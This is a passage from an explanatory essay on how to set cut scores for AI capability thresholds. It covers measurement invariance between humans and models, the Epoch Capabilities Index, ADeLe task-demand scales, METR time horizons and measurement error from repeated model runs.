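The check has two weaknesses. The item statistics cover all 73 students, not just the borderline ones, so a judge who carelessly estimated the average student's chances might have looked more accurate. A correlation also can't detect whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If every estimate had been 15 points too high, the cut score would have been too, but the correlation would have stayed the same.

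A better check would use only students near the cut score, but that leaves a small sample. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 15 of the 73 students were within five points of the cut score. For an item that 65% of borderline students can answer, a sample of 15 gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points. *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) covered 724 students and could examine the borderline group separately. Its 26 teachers estimated that group's performance less accurately than the whole group's, and neither set of estimates was very accurate.

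An evaluator who knew of four models near a capability threshold would have a standard error of about 24 points on the same item. Running each model a thousand times would measure those four very precisely, but the evaluator would learn little about the next one. Educational researchers have shown that judges are often poor at this task, but with so few models, AI evaluators could hardly find out how poor their own judges are.

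Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 AI models, but that many of these derive from a few pre-trained models. It is unclear what a representative sample of models would be, or even whether one model should count as an individual or as a whole population. Some researchers create "individuals" by instructing a model to play different characters, but the results may then depend on which characters they choose.

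Models that imitate students have a similar problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that item difficulty estimates become unreliable when the simulated students are too alike, especially for easy items that nearly all of them answer correctly. Other researchers fit IRT scales across whatever models are available or derive difficulty from the demands of the task.

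### Humans as a substitute population

If models can't supply the population, perhaps people can. Anthropic took this approach with its multimodal virology and sequence-design lines. To carry a cut score over from people to models, a test needs measurement invariance, which means that people and models of equal ability have the same chance on each item. Sühr and colleagues use the formal definition that Meredith gave in 1993:

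F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the examinee's answers to the test, ξ (xi) is the ability the test is meant to measure, y is any given level of that ability, and g is the examinee's group. F is the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once we know an examinee's ability, learning whether the examinee is a person or a model should not change the answers we expect.

A simple version of the underlying model shows what can go wrong:

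X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on one item, α (alpha) is a baseline, λ (lambda) is how strongly the score depends on ability, and ε (epsilon) is random noise. Suppose an item is worth 10 points, with α = 2 and λ = 1 for people. A person with an ability of 4 scores 6 on average, and a panel sets the cut score at 6. If α is 5 for AI models and λ is still 1, a model with an ability of only 1 also scores 6 on average and triggers the safeguards needlessly. If α is 0 instead, a model needs an ability of 6 to average the cut score, so the test will usually miss a model with an ability of 4 or 5.

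Researchers sometimes settle for metric invariance, a weaker property that requires only λ to be the same across groups. Comparisons within each group remain valid, but a cut score set on people doesn't carry over to models. Testing either property requires a sample of models that differ in ability, and there is no population of models to draw it from.

Ability tests do show violations. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, matched chatbots with students who had the same score on the rest of the test, and then compared how they did on each item. On the chemistry test mentioned above, their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 items. The two groups had similar overall success rates, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but very different results on some items:

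| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 items, the published success rates of students and chatbots have a correlation of about −0.07, so knowing which items students find hard would have been almost no help in predicting which ones the chatbots would miss. According to two chemistry experts, the chatbots avoided wrong answers designed to exploit common student misconceptions, but lost points on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

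As a control, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. On the university entrance exam, the preferred method flagged 10 of 40 items with the chatbots but none with the student groups. The control is not quite fair because the chatbot data came from six models run 20 times each, and six students who each took the exam 20 times might also have produced some flags. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably have different weaknesses, so any conversion between human and AI scores would soon be out of date.

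In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) found a somewhat closer match in reading. They compared how confident 18 smaller, openly available models were in the right answer with how many students chose it. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 on the best set of items, and some were negative on fourth-grade history.

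### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI and develop AI-specific tests instead. They argue that a test is calibrated for a defined population, so it can produce a score for a model outside that population without the score being meaningful. The trait itself may not apply to AI either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives.

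They add that a human-like score is poor evidence of a human-like trait. Personality questionnaires often contain pairs of opposite statements and reverse the scoring for one statement in each pair. A model that answers 5 on a five-point scale to both gets a 5 and a 1, for an average of 3. Average human scores in one reference sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that ignored the questions would still get a fairly typical human score.

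Most of their examples concern personality and general intelligence, but they also doubt that capability benchmarks are invariant between AI models. The widely used benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model that improved by 10 percentage points in law and fell by 50 in chemistry would still answer more questions correctly across the two subjects.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' questionnaire scores predict their behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then related practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users. The questionnaires passed some conventional checks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, and models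 with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as in humans.

The scores did not predict the models' behaviour. On sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers, and one small model kept its original answer on only 19% of the sexism items.

These results don't transfer directly to tests of dangerous capabilities. A question about someone's opinion of women invites a socially acceptable answer, which developers train models to give, whereas a virology question has a correct answer that the model either knows or doesn't. Scores still need to be checked against real tasks, since the questionnaires passed several of the usual checks but failed this one.

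### When the question is whether AI can do a job

Comparing AI with humans is easiest to justify when the test isn't meant to measure a hidden trait. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, warn against giving human psychological tests to AI, but they accept that if a system is meant to drive safely, it is reasonable to test its driving, as we do with people. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, makes the same distinction between testing a system on a specific task and measuring a general ability. Testing a specific task requires a precise definition of the task and a measure of performance, and it doesn't matter that the machine works differently from a person.

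Many capability thresholds are defined by human performance. If the threshold is the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, the model has to be compared with entry-level researchers, and measurement invariance is irrelevant. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing humans and models on human tests can offer valuable insights, but they object to treating the results as evidence of a shared trait.

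Most tests cover only part of a job, and people who rely on the scores assume that those who pass can do the rest. A bar exam doesn't check whether a candidate would invent court cases, because law graduates who can pass it rarely do. Language models have also passed bar exams, but they sometimes invent cases, and a US judge sanctioned three lawyers who had cited fake ones generated by AI. Comparing a model's exam score with the average lawyer's is therefore much less informative than comparing their work on actual cases.

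When a threshold concerns helping people do harm, evaluators can avoid part of this problem by testing people who use the model, as Anthropic did in its weapons-acquisition trial. These people form a population, and judges can have experience with borderline novices, collect item statistics from them and see how many succeed. Evaluators can't do this when the threshold concerns what a model can do on its own, as with automated AI research.

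## Scales that do without human examinees

In education, item difficulty comes from judges' estimates or examinees' answers. AI researchers have tried three other sources: the results of other AI models, written descriptions of what a task demands, and the time a skilled person needs to do it. A developer could set a cut score on a scale built from any of these. The time-based scale still depends on people, but it uses their working time as a unit of measurement rather than treating them as examinees.

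### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes an index that gives each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) saturate within months or years, and because analysts can compare two models directly only if both took the same benchmark. Their method is a form of IRT with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

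score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The score is the share of the benchmark that a model gets right. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The analysts then proceed in three steps:

1. They collect published and in-house scores and drop any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have 6,802 cells, so about four in five were empty.
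2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. A computer then adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.
3. They fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The analysts therefore give one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

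An invented example shows how this compares models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 2. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 2 units harder. Since the old and new models each scored 50% on their benchmarks, the new model is also 2 units more capable than the old one.

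The comparison depends entirely on the third model. If it had scored 98% on the easy benchmark because its training data included the answers, the estimated gap would have been almost 3 units. Real fits have many such links, so each one matters less, but the newest models often have the fewest.

On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the public index so that GPT-5 scores 150. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports scores on that version of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

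A developer could choose a value on this scale and require stronger safeguards above it, but the value would not correspond to any performance standard. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what a capability of 2.6 means. They suggest, among other options, measuring capability in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which would place o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. That comparison doesn't establish whether o1-mini needs stronger safeguards, just as a licensing board couldn't decide whether to license a candidate knowing only that they were halfway between two familiar doctors.

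Ranking at the top of the index also does not show that a model meets a particular written standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index.

The index also assumes that one number can represent a model's capabilities. This works fairly well for many benchmarks, and the method accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on those with more than 40 scores. But models from the same developer tend to depart from the predictions in similar ways. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. If a capability threshold concerns virology, a developer needs to know how far the model's virology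 ability differs from its general level, which a general index doesn't show.

I would therefore be wary of using a level on this index to trigger safeguards directly. The index seems better suited to deciding when to test again, for example whenever a new model scores a set amount above the last one that had a full round of dangerous-capability tests.

### A cut score on the rate of progress

A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research by dramatically speeding up the company's progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. This description already contains a cut score, a factor of 2. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index to look for such an acceleration.

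Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It took the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model, kept only the models that set a new high, and plotted their scores against time. It then chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

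Invented numbers show why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a company's best models score as follows:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 115 |

For simplicity, each line runs from the first model of its period to the last. The early slope is always 0.5 points a month. With a breakpoint at month 18, the late slope is 6 points in 3 months, or 2 a month, so the ratio of late to early slope is 4. With a breakpoint at month 12, the late slope is 1 and the ratio is 2. At month 6, the ratio is 1.6. The last model causes all the acceleration, and an earlier breakpoint averages its jump over more ordinary months. Anthropic's real range also includes the threshold of 2, so whether the company falls above or below it depends on the choice of breakpoint.

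The ratio also needs a scale with equal units throughout. Stretching only the top of the scale would change the ratio, though stretching the whole scale evenly would not. If each point above 109 were worth only two-thirds of an earlier point, the last 6 points would be worth 4 of the earlier ones, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.7. Anthropic's scale is also least certain at the top, because most of its benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level. The company named its choice of benchmarks as the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

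Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled its pace. Staff who made the main advances said in interviews that they had received little help from AI. The slope also reflected help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could speed up work only on its successors. Employees reported being about 4 times as productive with it, but research also needs computing power, and the company estimated that overall progress would less than double. When the company followed up early reports of major contributions by the model, the contributions turned out to be smaller than people had thought.

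These considerations are sensible, but none of them comes from the index. A slope can show that progress has sped up but not why, and the threshold depends on the cause. The interviews are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic again in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one, still short of doubling. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check much of this, because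 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Models that share ancestors

IRT estimates of difficulty become more precise as more examinees answer the items, provided the examinees are independent of one another. Students in different schools are nearly independent, but AI models often aren't, because developers build them on the same base models and train them on much of the same text.

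Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined two public collections of answers to MMLU, the benchmark with many law questions mentioned earlier. The collections contained 6,544 model entries, but they caution that these are not all independently developed model families. In one subject, models with similar average results fell into separate bands on a plot of estimated ability, and most of the models in one band were derived from Mistral, an openly available model.

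Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such clustering reduces the effective sample size. If n respondents come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ (rho), they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent respondents. For example, 6,500 models in families of 100 with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about 6,500 / 50.5, or 129, independent models. The true standard errors would then be about 7 times as large as those calculated by treating all 6,500 as independent. Nobody has established the right values for m and ρ, so these numbers only show how large the problem could be.

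The pool's other weakness is that it consists of whatever models developers happened to release and testers happened to test, and adding more models would not fix this. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items had a discrimination of zero, so a model's estimated ability made no difference to its expected success on them. Most of the models were openly available and from earlier generations. Many of these items would probably be easy for current models, and a pool of those models would then give different parameter estimates for the same questions.

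The way testers record answers can shift the scale too. One of the two collections recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 in the first collection and usually 1 in the second. For the 22 models in both, the right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared once the researchers counted the most probable option as the model's answer.

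Translating a test is a cleaner way to check whether item parameters are stable, because the models and the content stay the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted IRT separately in each. The average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.50 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. Difficulty estimates correlated more strongly between close languages (0.72 for German and Russian) than between distant ones (0.19 for French and Telugu), and much of the instability came from particular items rather than from a language as a whole.

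When the bookmark method uses a 0.67 chance of success, the cut score depends on the item's discrimination (a) as well as its difficulty. For an item with a difficulty of 1, the cut score is 2.42 if a = 0.5 but 1.35 if a = 2. On a scale fitted to AI models, using a 0.50 chance has the advantage of leaving out discrimination, the least stable parameter.

Difficulty is hard to estimate for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where a cautious developer would need accurate estimates. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty. The estimates will change as stronger models arrive, and the same numerical cut score would then represent a different level of capability. A developer could freeze the item parameters when it sets the cut score, but the errors in those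 parameters would then remain.

### Scales of task demands

A test taker's failure is easier to interpret if one knows what the task required. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that first rates every task's demands on 18 scales, each with a written rubric. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how much material it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more ability.

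Ratings run from 0, where the task makes no such demand, to "5+". The rubric describes each level and gives three example tasks. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 task instances, producing 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked them against human ratings. A separate scale records how hard the answer is to guess, for instance because there are no multiple-choice options.

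To measure a model's ability on one scale, the evaluator plots the model's success rate against the tasks' demand level on that scale. Suppose a model solves 85% of tasks at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 35% at level 4. If the evaluator defines ability as the level where success falls to 50%, as in IRT, the model's ability is about 3.4. The tasks must make few other demands, or the model may fail them for a different reason. Repeating this for every scale gives the model's ability profile.

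The researchers illustrate the use of a profile with a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. The table adds invented labels and a second task:

| Scale | Model's ability | Task A demands | Task B demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Scientific knowledge | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

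The model should fail task A, because the task demands quantitative reasoning at level 4 and the model has only level 2. It should usually succeed at task B, where its abilities exceed every demand by at least one level. The two tasks have the same average demand, and the model's average ability is well above it, so comparing averages would wrongly predict success at both.

A cut score on these scales would be a profile. A panel could take a dangerous task, such as repairing a failed laboratory procedure, rate its demands with the rubrics, and require safeguards for any model that meets all of those demands. If there are several ways to cause the harm, each would have its own profile, much as Irregular allows for several dangerous combinations of abilities. The panel would have to understand the task without having to imagine a borderline examinee.

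In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), several of the ADeLe researchers describe the method as "non-populational". Ordinary IRT needs a population because it estimates difficulty and ability from the same table of answers. ADeLe derives difficulty from the task and the rubric, so adding or removing a model doesn't change any other model's score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say this has become feasible because language models can rate tasks cheaply and the models being tested can answer thousands of questions, which few people would tolerate.

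In tests with 15 language models, a predictor trained on the demand ratings forecast success on individual tasks better than predictors based on the raw text, especially for new kinds of task. The profiles also showed patterns that a single index would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Many existing benchmarks required abilities other than those their designers meant to test, so a cut score on a raw benchmark total may not reflect the intended ability.

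ADeLe does not need a population of human examinees, but it keeps other assumptions. The most important is that the features a rubric's author considers demanding also make a task hard for AI. ADeLe's predictions support this for models and tasks similar to those in the study, but human intuitions about difficulty can fail, as in the earlier chemistry test, where different questions were difficult for chatbots and students. The language model that applies the rubrics is also part of the instrument. If a developer replaces it with a stricter one, every demand level and every measured ability may rise, which would change the result at any fixed cut score.

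These scales are also weak at the upper end. In principle they have no maximum, but the rubrics put everything from level 5 upward into one category, so they can't distinguish a task that would challenge an expert from one that would challenge a whole laboratory. A profile also leaves out what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better when they added tendencies such as risk aversion to the ability scores. And a project that takes weeks may fail because small errors accumulate, even if no single step exceeds the model's abilities. ADeLe rates the amount of material in a task, but a study of benchmark questions can't show whether that rating captures the demands of a long project.

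### Time horizons

METR uses a scale that most people can understand without explanation, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a model's time horizon at probability q as the human working time of tasks that the model solves with probability q. METR first finds out how long people take on each task. It then lets the model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

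log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. Setting p to q and solving for t gives the time horizon:

t = 2^((α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β)

For q = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, and the horizon is 2^(α/β). An invented model with α = 5.6 and β = 0.7 has these horizons:

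| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 38 hours |
| 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 80% | 65 minutes |
| 99% | 2.7 minutes |

A cut score on this scale therefore needs two numbers, a task length and a success rate. A company that wants to replace an engineer would care about the 80% or 99% horizon. A 10% chance of success may be enough for a cyberattack that is easy to retry, so a cautious developer should look at the 10% horizon. That horizon is also the hardest to measure, because it is often longer than the longest tasks in the test. Anthropic's earlier checkpoint, which required success on half of a set of tasks that take people 2 to 8 hours, was effectively a cut score of this kind.

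The time horizon is easier for a panel to interpret than the Epoch index. A panel can discuss whether a model that completes a week's work unaided needs stronger safeguards, but it would struggle to discuss a score of 150. The two scales are closely related, as Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A rise of 0.55 units, about a year's progress among leading models at the time, corresponded to a horizon 7.6 times as long.

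Measured horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 4 minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a cut score set at twice a model's current horizon gives a developer about three months' notice. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

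Estimates at the top of the range have been very uncertain. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cut scores at a working day (8 hours) and a working week (40 hours) would both fall inside that interval.

Changing the tasks also changes the estimated horizon of an unchanged model. When METR updated its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A developer with a fixed cut score would have seen some models move towards it and others away from it.

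### Is an hour always worth the same?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all models, and let the data determine its shape:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was therefore hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

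The researchers checked their estimates by predicting results on tasks they had left out of the fit. Both the simpler and the fuller version of their model beat a straight-line baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was largest for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

The flat stretch matters for cut scores because a tiny change in ability can move a model all the way across it. If a developer had set the cut score at 10 minutes, whether a model passed would have depended mostly on noise. Current models are far beyond 30 minutes, so this stretch no longer affects them, but there may be another one higher up. METR's tasks in this dataset took people at most about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line. Their plots can show a flat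 stretch only after someone has built the tasks and tested models on them.

They also found that using the fitted value of α itself as the measure of ability avoids the assumption. On a suitable scale, α tracked METR's published horizons almost exactly. But it has no unit of time, so a panel that used it would again have a number without a description, as with the Epoch index.

A longer time horizon on software tasks need not mean a longer one on other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which the time humans took predicted AI success poorly, both for understanding videos and for a wide range of economically useful tasks. METR's newer tests include work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse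 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from Epoch scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from converting one scale into the other, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, a gap this large means a cut score stated in hours is incomplete unless it also names the kind of work.

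### Whose hours?

Estimating a model's ability as a time horizon requires no human examinees, but the unit is the time people take to complete tasks. Professional software engineers typically made about four attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very long times less weight than an ordinary average does.

A different group of people would have produced a different scale. Suppose a specialist needs one hour for a task and a competent generalist needs eight. A model that solves such tasks half the time has a horizon of one hour based on the specialist's time and eight hours based on the generalist's, even though its answers are the same. If the threshold concerns help for novices, neither time is obviously the right one to use. Because only successful attempts are counted, the times for the hardest tasks also come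 from the few people who completed them.

This dependence is milder than the one in the previous section, where a virology cut score taken from human experts required measurement invariance. A time horizon requires only that human time predicts which tasks are hard for AI, and evaluators can check this with the models' own results. But people still have to do the tasks, which becomes expensive when each one takes a week. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common among the longest tasks, which now determine the horizons of the most capable models.

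## Measurement error when one model can be tested many times

On any of these scales, a model that scores just below the cut score may simply have been unlucky. Testing specialists usually describe such luck with classical test theory, which splits a score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the score an examinee gets on one occasion. T, the true score, is the average the examinee would get over endless repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. E, the error, is X minus T. Errors average zero because T is the average of the scores. A true score can still be wrong. If a grader gives a model five points too many every time, those five points are part of its true score.

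The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of E. Suppose it is 4 points and the errors follow a bell curve. A model whose true score is 3 points above the cut score will score below the cut about 23% of the time, and a developer who tests it only once may leave out safeguards the model needs.

### Why reliability depends on the group

Test publishers often quote a different figure, the reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between examinees:

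reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points for every student and AI model. Suppose also that true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points in a large group of students, but only 2 points among a few similar leading models.

- Students: 12² / (12² + 4²) = 144 / 160 = 0.90
- Models: 2² / (2² + 4²) = 4 / 20 = 0.20

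The test is equally precise for both groups. The 0.20 means that most of the spread among the models' scores is measurement error, so ranking them is nearly pointless. The same test could still support a pass-fail decision. If the cut score is 20 points above the models' average, for example, errors of this size will hardly ever change whether a model passes.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives a formula for calculating the standard error from the reliability coefficient: multiply the standard deviation of the observed scores by √(1 − reliability). The result is 4.0 points for both the students (12.6 × √0.10) and the models (4.5 × √0.80). An evaluator who combined the students' coefficient of 0.90 with the models' standard deviation would get 1.4 points, about a third of the real error.

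Unlike the reliability coefficient, the standard error carries over from one group to another, provided that errors are the same size in both groups. Errors may differ in size if the groups differ in ability. On 100 equally hard items, an examinee with a 50% chance of answering each correctly has a standard error of 5 points, and one with a 90% chance has a standard error of 3.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a language model that marks answers against a ten-point checklist and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the answers differed in quality. On 180 answers marked by a real model, the coefficient was 0.522, and error-free marking of the same answers gave 0.523.

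The same thing happens when AI systems are the examinees. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared systems on four sets of open-ended questions. When the comparison covered only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the sets.

### An examinee without memory

The definition of a true score assumes repeated testing, which is impossible with people because anyone who takes the same test twice remembers something of it. In their 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick got around this with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown many times whether he favours the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question each time. Brown is unsure of his view, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The share of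 yes answers is his own probability of saying yes, and finding it doesn't require questioning anyone else.

An AI model comes close to being Mr Brown, the hypothetical test-taker whose memory is wiped between attempts. An evaluator can start the model afresh, with no record of earlier attempts, as often as the budget allows. If it solves an item in 35 of 50 runs, its chance of success on that item is about 0.70, with a standard error of 0.065. The chance that at least one of many runs succeeds is a different quantity. A school can't retest a student this way, so it has to infer the size of the measurement errors from the answers of a whole group.

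Repeated runs of one model partly make up for the lack of a population of examinees, but they don't show how a borderline model would do on an item.

Models can be very consistent from run to run. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. Like any reliability coefficient, these correlations depend on how much the models in the group differ, so they would probably be lower for a group of more similar models.

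Rerunning a model under fixed conditions reduces the random error in its average score but not any systematic error those conditions cause. Fifty runs with the same unsuitable setting, for example, give a precise but biased estimate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that most AI evaluations tacitly rely on classical test theory, which treats error as random, even though models' scores shift systematically with settings, context and the choice of prompt.

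### More runs or more items

Even under ideal conditions, repetition removes only one kind of luck. Suppose a test has 100 items and a cut score of 0.80, and a model's average success rate is 0.78. The evaluator wants to know whether the model would stay below 0.80 across the whole range of tasks that the items stand for. The model may have been lucky in its runs (run noise), or the test may happen to contain items that suit it (item-sampling error). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two:

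variance of the average score = (B + R/K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K the number of runs per item. B is how much the model's chance of success varies between items, and R is the average variance between runs of the same item. Let B be 0.10. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A single right-or-wrong answer with an average of 0.78 has a total variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716.
2. Subtracting B leaves R = 0.0716.
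3. With one run per item, the standard error is √(0.1716 / 100) = 0.041.
4. With 50 runs per item, R/K shrinks to 0.0014, and the standard error is √(0.1014 / 100) = 0.032.

| Items | Runs per item | Answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.029 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.006 |

Running 200 items once gives a smaller error than running 100 items any number of times. After 50 runs of the 100 items, the 95% confidence interval is still 0.72 to 0.84, which includes the cut score of 0.80. To get an interval entirely below 0.80, the evaluator would need about 1,650 items run once each, or about 970 items run 50 times each.

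Miller warns against treating all the answers as independent. For 5,000 answers to 100 items, that mistake would give a standard error of 0.006, about a fifth of the correct value. Setting the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its answers) to zero doesn't remove the measurement error. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B, the variance between items, is 1/12. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every chance becomes 0 or 1 and B rises to 1/4. The noise between runs has become variation between items, which rerunning the model can't reduce.

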